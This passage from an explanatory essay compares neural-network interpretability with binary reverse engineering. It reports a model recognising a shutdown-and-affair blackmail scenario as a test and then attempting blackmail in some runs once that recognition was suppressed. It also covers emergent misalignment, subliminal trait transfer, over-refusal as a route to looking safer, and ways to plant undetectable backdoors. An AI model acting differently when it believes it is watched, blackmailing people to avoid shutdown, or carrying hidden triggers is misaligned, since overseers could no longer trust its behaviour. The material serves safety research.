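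Their Jacobian lens translates the activations at any point in a model into a ranked list of words. It starts from how much a small change in each activation would change the final layer, at the same position or later in the text. This depends on the prompt, so the researchers average it over 1,000 prompts. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises a final value by 0.02 on one prompt and 0.04 on another, for instance, the average rate is 3. The lens then calculates

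word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where h is the list of activations at the chosen point, J is the table of average rates for that layer, and W is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into word scores. The norm function rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The lens needs no training and little storage. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so a complete set of tables would contain about 138 million numbers. That is less than 1/400 of the number of weights in the cross-layer transcoder for the same model. The words also serve as ready-made labels, though they still need interpreting.

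In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another, they asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This replacement provides better evidence than a probe because it shows that the model uses the information.

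The lens also provided evidence, which ordinary tests had missed, that Sonnet 4.5 avoided blackmail in one test partly because it recognized the scenario as fictional. In the scenario, the model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. But the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the scenario, and in 71% of the runs the model wrote in its reasoning that this was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, that share fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused in most runs, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

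Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on two models with implanted faults. Its output included "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit reward models' biases, and "secretly" and "trick" for one trained to write malicious code. This is weaker evidence than a blind audit, because researchers who know the answer can easily pick out the right words from a long list.

A model can use information that the lens doesn't show, so an absence of suspicious words is not reassuring. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model gave a suitable adjective, but "adjective" never appeared near the top of the lens's list. It appeared there only when they asked which part of speech came next. The researchers accept that a well-practised harmful behaviour might go undetected in the same way. The lens also gives only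 single tokens, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

An older method called the logit lens leaves out the averaging and applies the model's final table directly to earlier layers, so it needs no preparation. Gurnee and colleagues found it quite useful but less reliable, particularly in earlier layers. In AuditBench, the logit lens gave the agent little benefit on any type of model.

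### Comparing the costs with those for binaries

The costs for networks and binaries are hard to compare because the questions and the checks differ.

| Question | Analyst | Cost | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the model answer one short prompt? | Researchers with full access and a transcoder | A few hours | Change some features and observe the output |
| What behaviour did somebody implant in the model? | Claude Haiku 4.5 agent with chat | 25,000 tokens | Compare ten guesses with the known behaviour |
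| How does a small unknown program work, and what are its weaknesses? | People with a decompiler, half the time with a language model's help | About 70 minutes | Mark a written explanation against a list |
| Can the analyst complete six tasks that require understanding a private program? | GPT-6 Astra with the binary and a debugger | $13.50 and 18 minutes | Automatic tests |

AuditBench is the closest equivalent to the reverse-engineering benchmarks, since the answer is planted in advance and each attempt can be graded. But the agent only has to find out what the model does, while an analyst who writes a decoder for an unknown file format has to find out how the program works. The agent also gets ten guesses. With a real model, an auditor would have to investigate all ten without knowing whether any of them was right.

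The explanation that takes 70 minutes for a small program applies to every input, while the attribution graph that takes a few hours applies to only one prompt, which makes it more like a debugger's record of a single run. Multiplying those hours by the number of prompts doesn't give the time needed to understand the whole model, because nobody knows how many prompts would be enough or how much of one explanation carries over to the next.

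Most questions about trained networks have no known correct answers against which to check an analyst's work. The closest substitute is the network's own behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding partly as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. An experiment could apply this definition to both compiled programs and networks. Analysts would study a binary or a network for ten hours, then predict its output on new inputs chosen by someone else. A second group would see only examples of inputs and outputs, because people can often predict a system's behaviour from its past behaviour alone. If the first group predicted no better than the second, ten hours of reading code or tracing circuits would not have measurably improved their predictions.

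## Changing a system without understanding it

A developer can correct a network's behaviour without being able to predict it from the weights. Much of Nora Belrose's 2023 argument for the term "white box" relied on this point. Gradients make such corrections easy, but this does not show that they also make a network easier to analyse. The corrections can also have unintended effects.

### One step of gradient descent

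Suppose a model estimates postage in pounds with two weights:

postage = w₁ × kilograms + w₂ × zones crossed

The weights start at 1 and 2. For a 3 kg parcel that crosses one zone, the model gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = £5. The right price is £4, so the squared error is 1. The gradient contains one number for each weight:

- for w₁: 2 × (5 − 4) × 3 = 6
- for w₂: 2 × (5 − 4) × 1 = 2

Both numbers are positive, so raising either weight would increase the error. Gradient descent lowers each weight by its gradient times a step size. With a step size of 0.05, w₁ falls by 0.3 to 0.7, and w₂ falls by 0.1 to 1.9. The model now gives 0.7 × 3 + 1.9 × 1 = £4, which is right. (I.e. this step size happens to suit this parcel; training a large network takes many small steps, because a gradient is accurate only for small changes.)

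Nobody had to know what either weight was for. The arithmetic would be the same if the inputs had no labels.

But the step also changed the price of almost every other parcel. A 1 kg parcel that crosses three zones cost £7 before and now costs £6.40. If £7 was right, the correction introduced a new error. Training on both parcels would fix this, since weights of 0.625 and 2.125 give the correct price for each. The second weight should therefore have gone up, but this could not be seen from the first parcel's gradient.

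### Patching a binary

Suppose a shop's program uses a short jump instruction to refuse a sale when the customer's balance is below the price. On an Intel or AMD processor, a short jump for "less than" starts with the byte 7C, and one for "less than or equal" starts with 7E. If an analyst changes 7C to 7E, the program will also refuse customers whose balance equals the price. It will handle all other sales as before, provided that it doesn't check its own code for changes. The analyst knows this from the definition of the instructions, without testing any sales, whereas fine-tuning a large neural network offers no comparable guarantee.

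Finding the byte is the hard part, because a large file contains many 7Cs and most have nothing to do with sales. The compiler may have copied the check into several places, and the analyst then has to patch each one. The program may also use the same check for something else. Trying nearby values doesn't help, because changing the byte to 7D reverses the test, and the program then refuses only the customers who can pay.

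### Whether gradients make a network a white box

Steven Byrnes used his examples of the box with knobs and the broken thermostat to argue that a system can be easy to change without being easy to understand, or easy to understand without being easy to change. The postage model supports his argument. Someone could correct it without learning that w₂ is the price per zone, and they wouldn't learn this from the gradients. The gradient for w₁ was three times as large as the gradient for w₂ only because the parcel weighed 3 kg and crossed one zone.

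Belrose could answer that control is what matters, and that gradient descent is hard to trick because its calculation includes the whole network. But training doesn't necessarily correct every weight in the calculation. Suppose the postage model has a third weight, a surcharge for express delivery, and none of the training parcels is express. The gradient for that weight is 2 × error × 0 = 0, so the surcharge keeps its initial value, even if that value is absurd. Real networks share weights between tasks, and developers often add a penalty that shrinks unused weights, so an unused behaviour may well fade during training, though not as a direct result of the score.

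Byrnes's *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* makes a related point about people, who can have a secret desire for years without acting on it and without their brain erasing it. He suspects that brains edit desires by a cruder method than gradient descent, so his example is better evidence about future AI systems that learn like brains than about language models.

### What gradients add to analysis

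Gradients help with some kinds of analysis. An analyst can calculate how an output would change with each input or activation and use this to estimate which ones contributed most, which is called attribution. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every activation, while testing the activations one by one would take a separate run for each.

The estimate can be badly wrong, because a gradient describes only small changes. Suppose an alarm's output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the strength of some feature. At x = 2 the output is 1, and raising or lowering x slightly has no effect, so the gradient is 0. Removing the feature, which sets x to 0, would lower the output to 0. A method called integrated gradients instead averages the gradient as x goes from 0 to 2. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct contribution of 1.

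Gradients can also guide a search for inputs that trigger a behaviour. With text, unlike images, the gradient can only identify promising replacements, and the analyst has to run the model to see which of them work. A typical password check in a binary can't guide such a search, because it returns the same refusal whether eleven of the twelve characters are correct or none are. A network with a hidden trigger phrase may or may not respond slightly to part of the phrase. The analyst also has to decide which output to search for.

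### Locating a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether finding where a network stores a fact helps in changing it. They used 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights.

The researchers use a method called causal tracing to locate a fact in the model. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 when prompted for the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding random noise to the representation of "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original values in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. If the probability rises to 0.462, restoring those layers has recovered half of the loss.

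They then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one, in different layers. If tracing showed where to edit, the edits should have worked best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. In layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

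Part of the reason is that ROME nearly always worked. Its average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in tests with other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information stored in other layers. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. The experiments covered short factual statements and two models that are small by current standards, so they don't show that locating a behaviour never helps to change it.

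### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found such misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

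Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a much stranger side effect than a wrong price for a second parcel. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a survey failed to predict it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got similar results in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after training, and identified ten features that strongly controlled the behaviour. The most influential feature represented a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

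According to this explanation, training strengthens a character the model already knows from its earlier training data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, linked such features to web documents about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy* gives a complementary explanation, that being bad in general is a more stable and efficient solution for the network than being bad on one subject.

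The question is still open, however. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reasons for the broad effect as contested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depends on details as minor as the length of the training answers. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports another researcher's warning that training on only narrow data is unrealistic and that developers should mix in ordinary examples.

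The remedies don't depend on settling this. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes how to prevent it by penalising any change in the model's answers on other subjects. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. This is like adding the second parcel to the training data, except that people only need to know that its price shouldn't change, not what the right price is.

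Knowledge of internals may help to predict side effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. Nadaf calculated how far the first training step would move a 14-billion-weight model towards a misaligned answer on each question. The calculated movement correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the movement later in training. But the forecast mostly identified questions on which any training would shift the answer, including training on the harmless version of the code.

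Nadaf also removed a few directions from the activations throughout training, which reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Even this intervention, which was based on the model's internals, had a side effect, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues later found a possible problem, which they call subliminal learning, with Belrose's proposal to train a fresh network on text from a fine-tuned one. In one experiment, they gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although owls never appeared in the data.

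The first results suggested that the effect might not be a problem for Belrose's proposal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student started from the same model, but not when their starting weights were independent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar pattern for abilities. A student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions became better at counting letters if it was the same model as the teacher. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

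Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that a shared starting point isn't necessary. They trained many students on number sequences and counted how many preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. These are their results for small Pythia models:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability among those students |
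|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between different models was usually weak, but the largest rise in the last row was 61 points. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from its text, those that shared its model had no consistent advantage.

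Reading the data is a poor safeguard. In Pythia, random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo, another family of models, the figure was 5% to 36%. Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the transfer to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small add-ons to the weights, but Tang and colleagues also observed the transfer when they trained all the weights.

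An analyst may do better by examining what training changed. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an acquired trait from the change in the student model's weights, without access to the training data.

These experiments don't refute Belrose's proposal. Their students had already learned language from other data, whereas her new network would learn it from the teacher's text. Most of the detailed experiments also used small models and studied preferences for animals. Her method might remove most unwanted traits, but a developer would have to test the new network to find out.

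### Ten failures corrected by AI agents

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for Belrose's view of control. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and kept improving their scores on several benchmarks. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method also outscored the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

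Most of this work didn't rely on knowledge of the models' internals. Of 1,601 proposed methods, 56% mainly used ordinary fine-tuning on examples and 28% trained the model to prefer one answer over another. Only 24% used activation steering, which adds or removes a direction associated with a behaviour.

Sycophancy was an exception. 74% of the methods for it used steering, including the winner, which steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and then trained the model to imitate the copy. This closed 26.4% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. The best result was 18.7% when the agents could train a model to imitate a copy of itself but not steer the copy, and 4.5% when they could only fine-tune on examples. Using the model's internals seems to have helped, though there was only one run under each set of rules. But an analyst can find a steering direction by comparing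 average activations on two sets of answers, which requires far less understanding than tracing a circuit.

In a separate test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and could change only the training data. After about 60 hours, its best version scored 65% for alignment on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

The corrections also had side effects. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten of the selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each fall was within the margin of error, but the fact that all ten scores fell suggests that the effect is real. When agents tried to correct ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion weights, the highest-scoring version reached 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable version scored 21.6.

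They had added that check in advance, because refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safer. They acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

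## What can be proved about the limits of analysis

An analyst can rule out a failure completely only by proving something about the program or network itself. Several theorems limit what such proofs can achieve, and Belrose appealed to two of them in her exchange with Byrnes. Most of these theorems establish less than people often assume.

### Rice's theorem

No tool can report correctly, for every program, whether that program can send out a customer's password. Rice (1953) proved more generally, in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem applies only to behaviour. Whether a file contains the byte 7C is a property of its text, and anyone can check it.

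The proof builds on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such a procedure existed, someone could use it to write a new program that checks whether any given program stops when run on its own text. The new program would run forever if the answer was yes and stop if it was no. Run on its own text, it would stop exactly when it didn't stop, which is impossible.

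Now suppose that the password tool exists, and that someone wants to know whether program A stops on the input 5. They write a short wrapper:

```
wrapper():
    run A on 5, with its network access switched off
    send the customer's password
```

The wrapper reaches its second line only if A stops on 5. The tool's result for the wrapper would therefore show whether A stops on 5, and the same method would work for any program and input. The tool would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so it cannot be built. Changing what the second line does proves the same for tools that check other properties.

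Rice showed that the result holds even if every program under consideration eventually stops and gives an answer for every input. These programs still have infinitely many possible inputs, and no general method can cover them all.

However, the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from analysing a particular program. Rice noted that there will be "special methods for particular functions". For example, an analyst can prove that the eight bytes of line_total return the lowest 32 bits of quantity times price for every order line. Programmers can also supply a proof with their program, or write the program in a restricted language that makes some errors impossible.

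Static analysers, which examine code without running it, get around the theorem by accepting mistakes of one kind. The company's tool could approve a program only if it has no instruction for sending data and can't load other code. All its approvals would be correct, but it would reject every web browser, even the harmless ones.

More refined tools give fewer false alarms. Suppose a price is between £10 and £50, and a program calculates

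discount = price ÷ 2

total = price − discount

An analyser that records only the range of each variable finds that the discount is between £5 and £25. It then calculates that the total is between £10 − £25 = −£15 and £50 − £5 = £45, and warns that the total could be negative. The total is actually always half the price. An analyser that also records how the price and discount are related would avoid this false alarm, but Rice's theorem guarantees that there will be other programs it gets wrong or can't decide. Many bug-finding tools avoid false alarms by reporting only errors they can trigger, but they miss some real errors.

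Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A program with limited memory and no further input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and so run forever. But one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so this exception is no help in practice.

### Checking every input of a network

A single pass through a neural network takes a fixed number of steps, and its inputs are numbers of limited precision. The network therefore computes a finite function, and every question about its behaviour is decidable in principle, because an analyst with unlimited time could try every input. If the second lender's network takes twelve 32-bit numbers, it has 2³⁸⁴ possible inputs, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵.

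A better method exists for networks that use ReLU. Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, replacing a negative input with zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Standard software can then quickly check whether any input produces both that pattern and an unwanted output.

For example, consider a network with two units:

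output = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

If x is between −1 and 1, the output cannot exceed 1. Checking four cases proves this for all of the infinitely many values of x. If the first unit is on and the second is off, the output is x, which is at most 1. If the first is off and the second is on, the output is also x, which is negative in this case. If both are on or both are off, x must be 0, and so is the output.

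The number of possible patterns doubles with each additional unit, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. At a billion patterns a second, checking them all would take more than 10⁷³ years.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that the problem is NP-complete. This means a proposed solution is easy to check, but a fast method of finding solutions in every case would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody has learned to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

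Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can test this condition:

result = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C))

For the condition "A or B or not C", the network computes 0 if A and B are false and C is true, and 1 otherwise. It then adds up the results for all the conditions. A puzzle with 50 conditions has a solution exactly when the output can reach 50. A fast method for checking networks would therefore also solve these puzzles quickly, and they are known to be NP-complete.

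The published proof had gaps. One is in a check that Katz and colleagues added because a network's inputs can be fractions. The check was meant to keep each input x close to 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to be between 0 and ε, where ε is a very small number. But x = 0.5 gives a sum of 0, which passes. With A = 0.5, the network would accept a contradictory puzzle that requires both "A or A or A" and "not A or not A or not A".

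Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the proof in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as an NP-complete one, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. However, if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

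NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and Katz and colleagues did much better than that on networks designed for a real task. They tested 45 networks from a prototype system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 ReLU units. For 42 of them, they proved in a total of less than eight hours that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" in a specified range of situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Their program, Reluplex, split a unit into its on and off cases only 52,080 times across all 42 networks.

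Such savings are possible because the question limits the inputs. If a unit's input can only be between 2 and 7, the unit is always on, so there is no second case to check. Reluplex also puts off splitting a unit into cases as long as possible, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units often settled all the others.

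Proving another property for 41 networks took longer, at four and a half days, and the program ran out of time on four more. It also found a situation in which one network gave different advice from the lookup table it was meant to replace. The program used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs are not completely rigorous.

These networks were good candidates for verification because their inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can state exactly what the networks must never do. Nobody has defined "gives dangerous medical advice" as precisely. For a language model, the lack of a precise property to verify may be a greater obstacle than NP-completeness.

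### Models that generate text step by step

A language model runs its network once for each token it produces and adds that token to the text it reads next. If this text could grow without limit and the model could carry out any program written in its prompt, the halting problem would apply, and no procedure could decide for every prompt whether the model would ever finish its answer.

Real models have a limited context window. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, reads only the last 1,000 tokens of the text, and always chooses the most likely next token. There are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible windows, so the model must eventually stop or repeat itself. Most services also limit the length of an answer. The question is therefore decidable, but there are too many possibilities to try them all.

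An agent with tools is closer to the case Rice's theorem covers. Suppose the agent writes a program, runs it, and deletes a file when the program finishes. Predicting whether the agent will delete the file then requires knowing whether the program finishes. The developer can avoid this difficulty by setting a time limit, or by not letting the agent delete files.

### Which models are easier to question

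*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses complexity theory to compare kinds of model. One kind counts as more interpretable than another for a given question if the problem of answering that question is in a lower complexity class. The models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to grant a loan.

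The comparison covers decision diagrams, perceptrons and ReLU networks with several layers. Decision diagrams are like decision trees, except that branches can rejoin. Perceptrons add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could changing at most k answers reverse the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
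| Do these particular answers guarantee the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k answers that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many possible applicants with these answers would get a loan? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The coNP-complete problems are as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution. Theorists believe that the Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

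The first question is easy to answer for a perceptron. Suppose it gives 5 points for a job, 3 for savings and 2 for a guarantor, and grants loans at 6 points. An applicant who only has savings gets 3 points. To find the smallest change that would get the loan approved, the analyst starts with the missing item worth the most points, the job, which raises the total to 8. In a network, a job and a guarantor might matter only in combination, so ranking the inputs separately can miss the best change.

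In this table, networks are never easier to analyse than decision trees or perceptrons, but which of those two is easier depends on the question. Finding the smallest set of answers that guarantees a decision is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees, which people often consider the most readable models. This is easy for perceptrons, but counting the successful applicants is hard for them. Barceló and colleagues also showed, under a further assumption and with limits on the weights, that finding the smallest set is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

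The paper doesn't claim that its definition of interpretability is the right one, and it acknowledges that the definition covers only the worst case and depends on the chosen questions. The definition also measures a computer's work rather than a person's, unlike Lipton's simulatability.

The results also give no reason to think that a network is harder to analyse than a binary. Part of the proof shows that ReLU networks can compute any combination of "and", "or" and "not". An ordinary program without loops can too, so the same questions about its behaviour are just as hard in the worst case.

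### Finding circuits

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024) that many versions of the search for a circuit inside a neural network are intractable in the worst case. Some remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network that has six parts and two yes-or-no inputs, here called p and q. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of those parts are 1.

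| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | q |
| 2 and 3 | p |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if p and q differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | 0 |

The identical parts cancel out, so the output is always q. Parts 1, 2 and 3 together also give q, and removing any one of them changes the result. This circuit is still not minimal. An analyst can remove parts 2 and 3 together, because part 1 gives q by itself. Parts 2 and 4 together also give q, though neither does alone. An analyst who found only that pair would have a correct explanation from which no part can be removed, but would miss the simplest explanation, which is part 1 alone.

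A weaker goal takes far fewer checks to reach. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it works and at least one of its parts is indispensable. To find one, an analyst can put all the parts in order and consider removing them one after another. The full network works and an empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more part must cause a failure. By repeatedly halving the range, the analyst can find such a point among a million parts with about 20 checks. A search that continues until no single part can be removed may need on the order of a trillion. However, a quasi-minimal circuit may consist almost entirely of useless parts.

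How much work each check takes depends on what the analyst wants to guarantee. Most researchers compare the circuit with the network on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead give both to a verification program, which proves that their outputs stay close for every input in a continuous region, such as all slight variations of an image. On small vision models, their circuits met this guarantee, while tiny input changes could make circuits chosen by sampling disagree with the network.

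Worst-case results may not reflect how hard trained networks are to analyse. People rarely train networks to encode difficult logic puzzles, and training sometimes produces regular structure, as it did in the small transformers that Huang and colleagues turned into short programs. But no theorem guarantees that a useful network will be easy to analyse, and people can deliberately make one hard to analyse.

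### Obfuscation in theory

Companies protect software with methods such as packing and virtualisation, which come without proofs. A much stronger guarantee would be that the text of a rewritten program reveals nothing people couldn't learn by running it. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no tool can guarantee this for every program.

The proof uses a peculiar program with two long, random secret numbers, a and b. It has two modes:

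- In the first mode, it returns b if the input is a, and 0 otherwise.
- In the second mode, the input is the text of another program. It runs that program on a for a limited time and returns 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only query this program has practically no chance of guessing a, so they see only zeros. Someone who has its text can extract the part that runs the first mode and give it to the second mode, which returns 1. This works however thoroughly a tool has scrambled the text, because the scrambled program must still behave like the original, so the text always reveals something that queries don't.

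The theorem shows that some unusual programs must reveal something, not that every program is understandable. Even the analyst who gets the 1 may still not know a or b. Other programs can hide information very well. For example, a login program can store a cryptographic fingerprint of a long random password instead of the password itself. An analyst can understand every line of that program and still have no practical way to log in.

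The same researchers proposed a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same results, nobody should have a feasible way to tell which of them an obfuscated program was made from. For example, one might multiply a price by a quantity, and the other might add the price repeatedly. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to achieve this for all circuits of polynomial size, meaning programs without loops that are of reasonable size. Their proof assumes that four mathematical problems are hard.

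Such obfuscation can hide how somebody wrote a program, which is often what an analyst wants to know. But the analyst may still be able to learn more than the program's behaviour. If a fact can be learned from every program of that size with the same behaviour, it may also be possible to learn it from the obfuscated version.

A single pass through a network is also a circuit in this sense. Under the theorem's assumptions, a developer could therefore obfuscate a network and publish the result, and anyone could read it in full without recovering the original weights. The theorem does not establish that this is practical for a large model.

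### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Cryptography can also hide a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways a dishonest company could do this when training a model for a customer.

The first works on any model and goes undetected by testers who can only send inputs. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a check for a valid signature hidden in the input, for example in tiny changes to an image's pixels. If the check finds one, the model gives the answer the company wants. Testers have practically no chance of producing a valid signature by accident, so the model seems normal to them. Somebody who examined the model's internals might notice the check, but still couldn't forge a signature.

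The second method works even when the customer has all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain algorithms that learn from random features, meaning that the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after it. The company uses the prescribed algorithm and data, but draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can feasibly distinguish them from truly random numbers without knowing the secret.

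An analyst could have every number in a model and unlimited test inputs, and still have no feasible way to tell a dishonest model from an honest one. This is the strongest argument against treating full access as a guarantee.

However, the second result doesn't cover the usual way of training a language model, in which gradient descent adjusts every layer. It also shows only that no feasible method can detect every backdoor, so some may still be detectable. A customer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to avoid it. In the second method, the company tampers only with the random numbers, so the customer could generate them herself and repeat the training.

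An attacker who can only poison the training data has fewer options. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If an attacker uses 1,000 labelled examples to teach a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with 1,000 similar examples could run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises the triggers equally well. If triggers are too hard to learn to recognise from examples, the attacker can't teach the model to recognise them either.

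Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both improved with more examples. With a cryptographically hard rule, both did no better than chance. But the defender needs examples already labelled as triggers, and an auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists usually has none. Kaneko notes that the result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor.

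### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Understanding a network can also reduce the computation needed to prove something about it. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by trying to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that had learned to find the largest number in a list.

The simplest proof runs the model on every possible list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 17 million. Now suppose an analyst discovers that the model pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. She can check how strongly the model prefers one number to another for each of the 64² = 4,096 ordered pairs, check the copying separately, and combine the results into a guarantee for all lists. (The real proofs are more complicated, but they save work in a similar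 way.)

The guarantee may be weaker than the truth because the proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the correct number leads the runner-up by 0.8 points, and ten small unexplained effects can each add or subtract 0.1. If their directions are random, they will typically add up to about 0.3, which is too little to change the model's answer. But the proof must allow for all ten reducing the lead, by a total of 1.0 point, so it can't count this answer as correct.

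Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs. They also used the strength of the guarantee to grade an explanation's faithfulness. This is attractive because a plausible but wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, only a long proof or a weak guarantee.

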